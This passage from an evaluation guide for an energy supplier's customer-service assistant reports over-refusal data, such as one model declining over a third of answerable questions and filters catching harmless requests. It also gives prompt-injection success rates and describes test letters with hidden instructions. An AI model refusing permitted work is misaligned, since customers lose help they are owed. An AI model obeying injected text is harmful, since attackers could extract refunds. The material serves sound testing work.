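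Progress has been quick in some settings. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. A later, stronger attacker might well have done better, as it did against Opus 5.

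Comparisons between companies are much less reliable. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published this comparison, and it is unclear whether the other models had extra safeguards. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. The remaining 2.87% is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were allowed. If it is the chance that each independent attempt succeeds, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 35% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded after hundreds of attempts, the result is excellent.

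TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through outside material also succeeded more often than direct ones on the earlier GPT-5.6. A supplier whose assistant reads uploaded letters should therefore give less weight to a good score on direct attacks. It should also check the date of any figure, since the model tested may have been replaced. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later.

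### How much a low rate proves

A low attack success rate shows that particular attackers, with a stated budget, seldom reached a stated goal against one version of the system. Success rates can be used to compare two versions or reject a bad one. They can't show that the system will make at most one wrong refund promise in 1,000 conversations, because that calculation assumes that tests and real conversations come from the same population. The assumption fails here because future attackers will choose their messages after seeing what works.

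Small rates also add up over millions of interactions a day, and AI4I points out that at that scale even the best models would produce a steady stream of harmful output under sustained attack. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The supplier should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can achieve. For example, if the refund software itself checks what an account is owed, the assistant can't overpay by €40, whatever text it has read, though it could still promise the money.

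A low rate of successful attacks does not measure failures that happen without an attacker, such as when an outdated tariff sheet misleads the assistant. Researchers at Princeton University argue that inconsistent and badly calibrated agents are themselves a security risk.

### Harmless requests refused

Every defence also turns away some honest people. Over-refusal is the share of acceptable requests that a system declines. To measure it, testers write requests that sound sensitive but deserve an answer, and run them alongside harmful ones on the same version of the system. Anthropic did this in seven languages, both on the bare model and with the instructions it uses in its own chat product:

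| Model | Harmful answers, bare model (%) | Harmful answers, chat product (%) | Harmless requests refused, bare model (%) | Harmless requests refused, chat product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Opus 5 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

For Fable 5.1, the product's instructions cut harmful answers to less than a tenth and raised refusals by only a third of a percentage point. A company that uses the model without those instructions has to write its own to get a similar result. Reducing one type of error doesn't always increase the other. In the chat product, Fable 5.1 does better than Sonnet 5 on both, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra also improved on both compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

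The refusal figures exclude refusals by Anthropic's separate production filters, which Anthropic switched off for this test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published at the launch of an earlier version, said that the filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found that they "appear quite sensitive". Most of the filters concern cybersecurity and biology, so an electricity customer would seldom trigger one. But if the electricity supplier added its own filter and it triggered in 5% of conversations, it would interrupt 1,000 people a day.

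The supplier can build its test from matched pairs of hostile and legitimate inputs. In one pair, a customer demands a refund that the policy rules out, and another customer asks in nearly the same words for a refund that is due. In another pair, one uploaded letter hides an instruction to the assistant, and the other contains an innocent instruction, such as "please send the final bill to my new address". The supplier should run both inputs in each pair through the complete system, including its filters, and repeat the test at several filter settings.

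The supplier also needs to know how common attacks are before it chooses a setting. Suppose 20 of the day's 20,000 conversations are attacks that would each gain the attacker €40. A filter stops 90% of them but also sends 2% of honest customers to staff, at €4 each. It saves €720 a day and costs about €1,600. If somebody posts a working attack online and attacks rise to 200 a day, the same filter saves €7,200 a day for about the same cost. The supplier could keep the stricter setting ready and switch it on when the number of rejected refund requests starts to rise.

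## Evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents

An assistant can quote last month's price, even when no one is attacking it, if the documents it reads are out of date. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the company first splits its documents into short passages. When a customer asks a question, a search program (the retriever) picks the passages that seem most relevant, perhaps five of them. A language model (the generator) then writes an answer from the question and those passages.

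Either the retriever or the generator can cause a wrong answer, and the remedies differ. Suppose the retriever finds the necessary text for 80% of questions. The generator answers 95% of those correctly and guesses right on 10% of the questions where the text wasn't found. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78%. A perfect generator would raise accuracy only to 82%, but a retriever that found the text for 95% of questions would raise it to 91%. The supplier can't tell from the overall score alone which part to improve.

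### Scores for retrieval and for the answer

- Retrieval precision is the share of the retrieved passages that are relevant.
- Retrieval recall is the share of all relevant passages that appear among the retrieved ones. *RAGExplorer* (2026) gives the usual formula, recall@k: the number of relevant passages in the top k results, divided by the number of relevant passages in the whole collection.
- Context recall is the share of the facts needed for a correct answer that the retrieved text contains.
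- Faithfulness is the share of claims in the answer that the retrieved text supports.
- Answer relevance measures how directly the answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true.
- Correctness is agreement with the right answer, which somebody has to establish without relying on the retrieved text.

Suppose a customer writes, "I'm moving out. What do I have to do, and when do I get my credit back?" A correct answer needs four facts: the customer must give two weeks' notice and send a meter reading on moving day, the final bill comes within six weeks, and the supplier repays any credit 14 days later. The retriever returns five passages. Two of them contain the facts about notice and the meter reading, and none contains the other two. Retrieval precision is 2/5, or 0.4, and context recall is 2/4, or 0.5.

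The assistant's answer makes five claims. It correctly mentions the notice and the meter reading, and adds that the app accepts readings and that there is no exit fee. The retrieved passages support all four. The fifth, that the credit will arrive within three days, appears nowhere in them. Faithfulness is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. This score is fairly high, but the invented claim is about money, and the customer may plan around it.

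An answer can have a perfect faithfulness score and still be wrong. Suppose the price of electricity rises from 31 to 34 cents on 1 April, but the old tariff sheet is still in the document store. A customer asks for the current price, the retriever finds the old sheet, and the assistant answers "31 cents". The retrieved text supports the answer's only claim, so faithfulness is 1.0. If one conversation in ten asks about prices, this one sheet could cause 2,000 wrong answers a day, 20 times the supplier's limit.

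Context recall would reveal the fault if the tester's answer key is up to date, because the retrieved text doesn't contain the new price. But if a team generates its questions and answers from the same document store, the key will also have the old price, and every score will be perfect.

### How Ragas computes its scores

Ragas is a popular open-source tool that scores RAG systems automatically. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced its original three scores, which need no answer key and used GPT-3.5 as the judge.

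To score faithfulness, the judge breaks the answer into short statements and checks whether the retrieved text supports each one. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the total.

To score answer relevance, the judge reads only the answer and writes several questions it could be answering. Ragas turns these questions into lists of numbers, measures how similar each one is to the customer's real question, and averages the results. With similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the score is 0.85. An incomplete or rambling answer should lead to less similar questions, but an answer that confidently states the wrong price can score as high as one that states the right price.

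For context relevance, the judge copies out the retrieved sentences that could help answer the question. The score is the number of those sentences divided by the total number retrieved. If two sentences out of 20 are useful, the score is 0.1, even if those two contain everything the customer needs. The score therefore measures how much irrelevant text the retriever returned and can't replace context recall.

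Es and colleagues tested Ragas's scores on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. The scores matched human judgments of which of two answers was more faithful in 95% of cases, which answer was more relevant in 78%, and which of two contexts was more relevant in 70%. The faithfulness test was easy because one answer in each pair came from a model that was not given the page, so the 95% figure is weak evidence that Ragas can find one invented claim among five.

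### How ARES trains and corrects its judges

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, replaced the general-purpose judge with small models trained on the company's own documents. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model writes questions and answers from the company's passages. ARES drops any question that doesn't retrieve its own source passage as the top result. It then creates bad examples to match the good ones. Some are easy to spot, such as an answer to a different question. Others are harder, such as a neighbouring passage from the same document or an answer that contradicts its source.
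2. ARES uses these examples to train three judges, one each for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance.
3. The judges grade a large sample of the RAG system's output. People label at least 150 examples, and ARES uses prediction-powered inference to correct the judges' averages and calculate a confidence interval.

The researchers tested ARES on six datasets. For each one, they built nine mock systems by mixing good and bad examples, so that the true success rates ran from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well ARES ranked the nine systems. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. On context relevance, ARES averaged about 0.92 and Ragas 0.87.

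The gap looked far larger on individual examples, where ARES judged context relevance correctly in 83% of cases on average and Ragas in only 23%. Ragas ranks systems well but does much worse than a coin toss on these yes-or-no judgments, so it is probably measuring something other than whether a context is relevant. Its score measures the density of useful sentences, which doesn't translate naturally into "relevant" or "irrelevant".

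The correction makes the average more accurate but doesn't change the judge's individual verdicts. On one set of real chatbot replies, ARES estimated that 47.8% were faithful, close to the true 45.8%, although its judge assessed only 62.5% of the replies correctly. The supplier could use such a judge to estimate a failure rate but not to pick out the bad conversations.

The judges also perform poorly on material unlike their training data. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues applied English-trained judges to other languages, Kendall's tau fell to 0.33, which means that the judges put about a third of the pairs of systems in the wrong order. For computer code it was 0.28. A supplier with German-speaking customers would have to train judges on German documents.

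### How RAGChecker traces an error to its source

Ragas and ARES score the retriever and the generator, but neither compares the answer with an answer key. RAGChecker does. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RagChecker*, split both the system's answer and a reference answer into claims. A checking model then looks for every claim in the other answer and in each retrieved passage. Where a claim appears, and where it is missing, suggests what went wrong:

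| Finding | In the retrieved text? | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer lacks a needed fact | No | The retriever missed it |
| Answer lacks a needed fact | Yes | The generator overlooked it |
| Answer contains a wrong claim | Yes | The generator relied on misleading or outdated text |
| Answer contains a wrong claim | No | The generator invented it |
| Answer contains a correct claim | No | The generator used its own knowledge |

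The last row describes a risk rather than an error. If the model learned the supplier's price from its training data, it will keep giving that price after the next increase.

In the moving-out example, the answer lacks the dates of the final bill and the repayment. Neither date is in the retrieved text, so the supplier should fix the search. The generator used both needed facts it received, but it invented the three-day figure for the repayment.

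RAGChecker would also count the claims about the app and the exit fee as wrong because they are missing from the reference answer, even though both are true. The reply's claim precision would be 2/5 instead of 4/5. A reference answer must therefore include every fact that a good reply might mention, or the tester must check the "wrong" claims by hand.

This may explain part of a result in *RAGChecker* (2024). In the best of eight systems, which used GPT-4, the retrieved text supported 93% of the claims, but only 62% matched the reference answers. About 85% of the non-matching claims came from the retrieved passages, and the model had invented the rest. Some of the non-matching claims were presumably true extra details, but a team that measured only faithfulness would have missed most of the gap between these answers and the expected ones.

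The same experiments show why a better retriever may improve answers only slightly. When the researchers raised the number of retrieved passages from five to 20, the share of needed facts in the retrieved text rose from 61.5% to 77.6%, but the overall score, which combines claim precision and recall, rose only from 51.7% to 53.4%. The models are old, but the supplier could use the same method to check whether its own generator fails to use facts that the retriever finds.

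### Testing the tools

Evaluation tools for these systems often disagree with each other. Neloy and Islam (2026), in *A Meta-Analysis of Evaluation Framework Reliability and Cross-Domain Generalization*, ran 20 of them on the same 200 examples, each with a question, retrieved text and an answer. The median correlation between two tools was 0.21, and some pairs had negative correlations. When the researchers looked for consensus across groups of similar tools, they classed 92.5% of the examples as contested.

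The 20 tools were meant to measure different things, so the numbers are less damning than they sound. The similarity measure BERTScore and RAGChecker, whose main scores depend on a reference answer, are both among five outliers whose scores had an average correlation of 0.01 with each other. A faithful answer from an outdated document should score high on faithfulness and low on correctness, so disagreement between a tool that measures faithfulness and one that measures correctness can mean that both are working. Requiring groups with different aims to agree also makes a "contested" verdict likely.

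The average correlation of 0.55 among tools that use LLM judges is more worrying, because these tools are meant to measure more similar things. Squaring it gives 0.30, so one such tool's scores typically account for less than a third of the variation in another's. Neloy and Islam conclude that the tools do not measure a single quality. The supplier should therefore not compare its score of 0.9 from one tool with a vendor's 0.9 from another. It also needs human grades, because agreement between tools can't show which of them is right.

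In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) collected such grades at the telecoms company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about the company's business documents, and two raters scored one RAG system's answers from 1 to 5. Their scores had a correlation of 0.85. Brabant then compared the raters' average scores with metrics from the libraries Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik.

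RAGChecker's metrics, especially recall, correlated strongly with the human scores. Metrics of faithfulness and hallucination correlated weakly, which is unsurprising because they don't use the reference answer. METEOR, an old measure of word overlap that many researchers consider obsolete, did surprisingly well. RAGChecker was among the best here even though it was an outlier in the 20-tool comparison, so an outlier isn't necessarily a bad tool.

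The study also shows why the supplier should measure recall by passage rather than by document. Human scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the share of the needed words that the retriever found, but only 0.05 with whether it found the right document. A 40-page contract can count as "found" even if the retriever returned the wrong page.

RAGChecker's claim recall had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with people's scores for the final answers, which is suspiciously high for a metric that is supposed to judge only the retriever. Brabant suspects that it partly measures how easy each question is. A metric that measured only difficulty would correlate well with human scores but be useless for choosing between systems, because it would give them all the same result. The study tested only one system, so it can't show whether question difficulty explains the correlation. Brabant recommends validating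 metrics on at least two systems, and the supplier can do this with the two or three versions it is already comparing.

Ragas looks much better in some tests. In *ragR* (2026), a version of Ragas for the programming language R had an average score within 0.09 of the human average in 10 of 12 comparisons, each based on 30 questions. But in two of the three experiments, the human raters gave every answer full marks for relevance, so those experiments show that the tool gives good answers high scores but provide little evidence about whether it gives bad answers low ones.

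### Questions that the documents only partly answer

Customers often ask several things at once, and the documents may cover only some of them. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, built 30 test cases, each with a three-part question and reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. With no instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and admit any gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%. Llama then also withheld 7% of the answers that the material did contain.

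The instruction did not stop the models from overstating what the documents said. If a document said that most courses require an English score of 6.5, a model might answer that "the score needed is 6.5". The supplier's assistant could similarly turn "most smart meters support the night tariff" into "your meter supports it". Both people and LLM judges found these errors hard to classify.

Mohammadi labelled 20 responses by hand, 15 with an unsupported claim and five without. Ragas gave all 20 a faithfulness score below 1, and no cut-off separated the two groups. It counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, so it penalised the honest reply that the instruction requires.

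In *RAGVUE*, Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026) make nearly the opposite complaint, that Ragas can give vague or unsupported answers middling or high faithfulness scores. Their tool credits a claim only if names and dates match the retrieved text exactly. Both complaints can be true, since a judge can be too harsh on a refusal and too lenient on a vague answer. A team should count refusals separately and exclude them from the faithfulness calculation.

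Changing the judge also changed which model appeared better. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own answers and Llama's, it rated itself as handling ten percentage points more of the question parts correctly. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, Haiku was two points behind Llama, with a confidence interval from 11 points behind to eight ahead. Levy and colleagues had found that switching judges preserved the ranking of RAG systems, but the supplier can't count on that when two systems are close. Mohammadi's study is a small pilot in which one person wrote the cases, the grading rules and the hand labels, so its results are a good reason to check a judge on refusals but don't give a precise estimate of how often judges fail.

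### When the right answer is "I don't know"

As with refunds, a test for missing information needs both kinds of case: questions that the assistant should decline and questions that it should answer. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models fictional company documents and removed the passages that contained the evidence. They also tested a few cases with contradictory or cut-off passages. Three of the models scored as follows in English:

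| Model | Correctly declined (%) | Wrongly declined an answerable question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 93.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7 | 1.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 recognised gaps best but refused more than a third of the questions it could have answered. To weigh missed gaps against unnecessary refusals, the supplier can use the cost comparison it already uses for handovers to staff. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

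The same study found that nearly all the models failed to extract the relevant data when a long table was split across several passages in shuffled order, even though each passage repeated the column headings. This fault would directly affect a tariff sheet, so the supplier should include questions whose answers lie near the bottom of its longest price table, and keep tables whole where it can.

### Outdated and conflicting documents

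An outdated document can cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. They first asked each question without any documents, then added one genuine but outdated document. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without documents, but got 74 of those wrong when the outdated document was added.

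With no instruction to trust it, the document overturned 37% of one Qwen model's correct medical answers and 30% of a Llama model's. An instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 75% and 66%. The instruction that stops the supplier's assistant from inventing facts therefore also makes it more likely to repeat outdated ones. The assistant is probably even more exposed than the models in the study, because they could give the current answer without the document, while a general-purpose model cannot do that for a price that changed last week.

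In a second experiment with 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the same dated document and changed only the date of the question. Models hardly changed their answers when they saw only the dates. Once the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

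A tariff sheet should therefore state "valid until 31 March 2026", not just "published January 2026", and the assistant needs today's date. The supplier can also have the retriever favour newer documents, but in the study this reduced the harm by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and wrong dates could make it favour the outdated text. Removing expired sheets from the store would be safer for current prices, but a customer disputing a February bill needs the old price. The test should include questions about both current and past prices, with the current and expired sheets in the store.

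*LayerRAG-Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to company policies. It covers 80 policies, each with a current and a superseded document. Each policy has three near-duplicate tasks, built from template versions of the same question, for 240 tasks in total. An answer gets no credit for support from the superseded document. The benchmark also covers faults such as documents the user has no permission to see, where the right response is a safe refusal.

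### Irrelevant passages and wrong citations

A retriever that returns more passages is more likely to include the right one, but also returns more distractions. In *RAGGED*, some models improved as the number of passages grew and others got worse, and changing the retriever or the prompt did not fundamentally alter this pattern. To find its own model's limit, the supplier can adapt its long-document test by surrounding the correct passage with five, ten and 20 similar but wrong ones. For a customer on a household tariff, these could include passages about the business tariff, since random pages about company history would be too easy to ignore.

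Citations need a separate check, because faithfulness compares an answer with all the retrieved text. If the assistant gives the right notice period but links to the page on solar panels, faithfulness is still 1.0 as long as another retrieved passage supports the claim. The tester should open each cited passage and calculate two rates: the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to, and the share of claims that have at least one supporting citation. A working link can also lead to a page that contradicts the claim, as happened to Air Canada's customer.

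### What current benchmarks and leaderboards measure

One of the closest public tests to company use is EnterpriseRAG-Bench. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, most of them at the software company Onyx, generated about 500,000 documents for an imaginary firm, including emails, chat messages and support tickets. They added misfiled, near-duplicate and contradictory files, and wrote 500 questions. They then tested three ways of searching, all with GPT-5.4 writing the answers:

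| | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Agent that explores the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Required facts in the answer (%) | 56.0 | 42.9 | 61.1 |
| Required documents found (%) | 68.4 | 46.0 | 55.8 |
| Irrelevant documents per question | 9.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

Keyword search, the oldest of the three methods, gave the most correct answers. It beat search by meaning even on questions written to avoid the documents' wording, possibly because the models used to search by meaning are trained mostly on public text, which contains few internal code names. The agent's answers contained the most required facts, but the agent could take up to ten minutes per question, which is too slow for a customer chat.

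All three systems recognised every question whose answer was not in the documents. There were only 20 such questions, so by the 3/n rule the true failure rate could be as high as 15%. Retrieval got worse as the collection grew from 5,000 documents to more than 500,000, so a supplier that tests on a small sample of its documents will probably overestimate how well its retriever works.

The benchmark's leaderboard gives each correct answer a score equal to the share of required facts it contains, and each incorrect answer zero. This rule is sensible because correct details can't make up for a serious error. But Sun and colleagues remove citations before grading, so a system with useless links could still rank first.

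Vectara's leaderboard, which is narrower, has tracked since 2023 how often models make claims that the text they are given doesn't support. Existing automatic detectors had proved too limited, so *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version, in which an LLM judge is given examples of errors that people have marked. This version covers summaries, question answering and turning data into text. It can help the supplier rule out a generator that often invents facts, but it doesn't test whether the source text is correct, so the top-ranked model could still repeat mistakes from an old tariff sheet.

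### A minimum set of measures

A small team doesn't need 20 metrics. The supplier could start with these:

| Measure | Test questions | Where to look if the result is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, against current answers written by staff | 300 answerable questions from real customers | The next two rows |
| Context recall | The same 300 | Search, the splitting of documents, missing pages |
| Faithfulness, with refusals left out | The same 300 | The generator and its instructions |
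| Correct and mistaken refusals | 100 unanswerable questions and the same 300 | The instruction about gaps |
| Correctness after a price change | 50 questions about old and new prices | Expired documents and missing validity dates |

If the assistant shows links, the supplier should also measure the share of citations that support their claims. Staff should grade at least a sample of answers for correctness, and check the judge separately on refusals and on overstated claims. Whenever a tariff changes, the team should rerun the last test before customers see the new sheet.

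The decision to release the assistant should depend only on correctness and the refusal rates, because they measure what happens to customers. Context recall and faithfulness help the team find the cause of a failure. Showing that the assistant meets the supplier's limit on wrong prices would take 600 tests with no wrong price, so these 300 questions are too few.

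## Measuring speed, behaviour under load and recovery from faults

A correct answer doesn't help a customer who has given up waiting for it. The supplier also needs to know how quickly the assistant replies, whether it stays quick during a storm, and what it does when one of its tools stops working.

### Measures of speed

- Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply.
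- Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between the tokens that follow.
- Total time runs from sending the request to receiving the last token.
- Throughput is the amount of work the whole system completes per second, in tokens or requests.
- Goodput is the number of requests per second that the system serves within its time limits.

The first three are related:

total time = TTFT + (output tokens − 1) × TPOT

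With a time to first token (TTFT) of 0.8 seconds and a time per output token (TPOT) of 0.04 seconds, a reply of 281 tokens takes 12 seconds. HELM's runtime formula has a similar form but leaves out time spent in a queue, which TTFT includes.

The supplier should measure response time from the moment the customer presses "send". If the assistant spends 1.5 seconds searching documents and looking up the account before it calls the model, and the model then takes 0.8 seconds to produce its first word, the customer waits 2.3 seconds for that word.

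An average can hide very long waits. If 99 requests take 2 seconds each and one takes 60, the mean is 2.6 seconds. Testers therefore report percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the median (p50), and 99% finish within the 99th percentile (p99). Engineers call the delay of the slowest requests tail latency.

Tail latency is worse for agents, because one task may need many calls. If 1% of calls are slow, and slow calls occur independently, about 10% of ten-call tasks include at least one. In practice, slow calls tend to cluster at busy times, so fewer tasks include one, but those that do often include several.

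### Why a busy server is slower for everyone

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single request. A server therefore groups requests into a batch and writes one token for each in every pass. Suppose a pass takes 20 milliseconds with one request and 40 milliseconds with 32. A customer alone on the server gets 50 tokens a second. With 32 customers, each gets 25, but the server writes 800 a second in total, which is 16 times the throughput.

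Modern servers let requests join and leave the batch between passes, so a short reply doesn't wait for a long one to finish. A new request still waits if the batch is full, and a very long prompt can delay the next token for every other request in the batch.

### Finding the breaking point

Suppose 1,800 of the supplier's 20,000 daily conversations arrive in the busiest hour of the evening, and each needs four requests to the model. That makes 7,200 requests an hour, or 2 a second. If each lasts 12 seconds, the average number in progress is:

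arrival rate × time per request = 2 × 12 = 24

The supplier's servers therefore have to handle about 24 requests at once, and more when arrivals bunch together. If the larger batch slows each request to 18 seconds, 36 requests will be in progress at the same arrival rate.

A load test shows whether the system can cope:

1. Take the arrival times and the lengths of messages and replies from a busy hour in the logs, and replay them against a test copy of the whole system. The messages should differ from one another, because servers often store the processed form of a repeated prompt and answer it unusually fast.
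2. Raise the arrival rate in steps, holding each for at least ten minutes, until the system misses its time limits.
3. Return to the normal rate and send a sudden burst. Measure how long the system takes to recover.

The test program must send messages on schedule even when replies are late. If it waits for each reply before sending the next message, it slows down along with the server and hides the overload.

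Suppose the supplier wants 99% of requests to produce a first token within 2 seconds and a full reply within 20. Ten-minute tests might give these results:

| Requests per second | Median TTFT (s) | p99 TTFT (s) | Throughput (requests/s) | Within both limits (%) | Goodput (requests/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 99.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 99.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 97 | 2.9 |
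| 4 | 3.0 | 14 | 3.9 | 40 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 75 | 149 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.05 |

Throughput is highest in the last row, but goodput collapses because almost no requests are answered in time. Five requests arrive each second and the server can finish only four, so the queue grows by one every second. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 150 seconds.

The assistant passes at the normal peak of 2 requests a second but fails at 3, so it has little spare capacity for a storm. The test at 2 a second also needs repeating, because ten minutes at that rate produce only 1,200 requests and the p99 depends on the slowest 12.

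For the burst, the supplier could send 10 requests a second for one minute and then go back to 2. The server finishes 240 of the 600 requests in that minute and needs another three minutes to clear the remaining 360.

A company that rents its model from a provider may hit the provider's rate limit before any hardware limit. If each request contains 4,000 tokens of instructions, documents and conversation, 2 requests a second use 480,000 tokens a minute. The company should check that its contract allows this rate and tell the provider before running the test.

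### MLPerf and what it leaves out

MLPerf Inference is the best-known speed benchmark for AI hardware. MLCommons, an industry group, fixes a model, a dataset and an accuracy target for each test, and companies report how fast their machines run the model. In the offline scenario, all the work is available at once, so a machine can use the largest efficient batches. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random and the machine must meet latency limits. The interactive scenario has tighter latency limits.

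In the server test of Llama 2 70B, the 99th-percentile latency limits were 2 seconds for the first token and 0.2 seconds for each later one. In 2025, MLCommons added an interactive version that lowered these limits to 0.45 and 0.04 seconds. A machine's throughput is therefore hard to interpret unless the scenario is named.

The latest round, version 6.1, came out on 16 September 2026 with a record 30 organisations taking part, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). It added tests of a coding agent on small local machines and of a complete RAG pipeline. The RAG test times the search, the re-ranking of passages and the writing of the answer together, and for the supplier it is closer to real use than a test of a model alone.

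HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD chips came first in both the offline and server tests on the model DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 entries used 288 chips, so the ranking doesn't show whose chip is faster. Nvidia's software improvements since the previous round, in April, raised its performance by up to 1.6 times on the same hardware.

MLPerf Inference also omits much that a customer of an API (a model rented over the internet) would notice. Digital Matters points out that the results include no prices, that companies tune their software for the test, and that a cloud service adds its own queues and rate limits.

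MLCommons (2026) has begun to fill part of this gap by announcing MLPerf Endpoints, a test program that can connect to any model's web address, including a commercial service's. It varies the number of simultaneous requests and plots total throughput against the speed each user gets. The charts show only measured points, because a smooth line between two points could suggest performance that no machine reached. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* site also charts 99th-percentile time to first token (p99 TTFT) as the number of users rises.

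Version 1.0 results followed in November, and NVIDIA (2026) used them to promote its new Vera Rubin system for agents, whose conversation histories grow with every turn. But companies that submit results may retune their batch settings for each point on the curve, whereas an API customer gets whatever setting the provider chooses. The supplier should therefore test its own provider during the hours when its customers send messages.

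### Reasoning time and quality

Reasoning before the reply often improves answers to hard questions, but the customer has to wait for it. At 50 tokens a second, 1,500 tokens of hidden reasoning add 30 seconds before the first visible word. Some test programs measure time to first token up to the first reasoning token, so they report a much shorter wait than the customer experiences.

Suppose the supplier tests three reasoning settings:

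| Reasoning setting | Right, with no time limit (%) | Right within 20 seconds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 91 | 90 |
| Medium | 94 | 92 |
| High | 96 | 79 |

If the test ignored response time, the high setting would score best, even though it is the worst for customers who leave after 20 seconds. The time limit should be based on evidence about how delay affects satisfaction. The supplier should run the test at peak load, because more replies will miss the limit when the server is busy.

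More reasoning doesn't always help. In Manik and Wang's comparison of seven open models, the best overall score came from a model that was not told to reason step by step. Some apparent failures of another model, Phi-4-Reasoning, were replies in which the grading program couldn't find a final answer. Extra reasoning also helped little on the picture questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. The supplier could use a low reasoning setting for questions about opening hours and a higher one for disputed bills, as long as it tests the rule that chooses between them.

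A limit on reply length can also cut off a model's reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on several hosting services. On hard scientific questions, the services with the strictest output limits scored at most half as high as a reference copy of the model. A published accuracy figure therefore applies only to the reasoning setting and output limit used to measure it.

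### When the servers change the answers

Faults in the serving equipment can make a model's answers worse even if nobody changes the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three such faults that overlapped in August and early September:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour.
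- A wrong setting on one type of server occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- A change to the code that picks each token exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for the chip. The server sometimes dropped the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

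About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so a customer whose first request went to the wrong server would probably be sent back there. The same people can therefore get bad service repeatedly even when the average rate of misrouting is low.

Anthropic said it was slow to detect the fault because its evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage. Such a fault is hard to find because most requests are unaffected. If misrouted replies are wrong 20 percentage points more often than usual, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers overall accuracy by only 0.16 points. Misrouting 16% lowers it by 3.2 points, which might show up in a 500-question test, but only if someone ran the test during the hour when misrouting was that high.

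Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, though the company gave an unusually detailed account and admitted several errors. Complaints continued after it improved its tests. In April 2026 it published another postmortem after users had objected for some time to Claude Code's performance, according to Fortune (2026).

An open-weight model's performance can also depend on which company hosts it. Hosts may store the model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory, limit the length of inputs, or convert its tool requests into a different format. Some services running gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of tool use, while Artificial Analysis's reference copy scored 37%. Most services offering DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference copy, so the problem varies by model.

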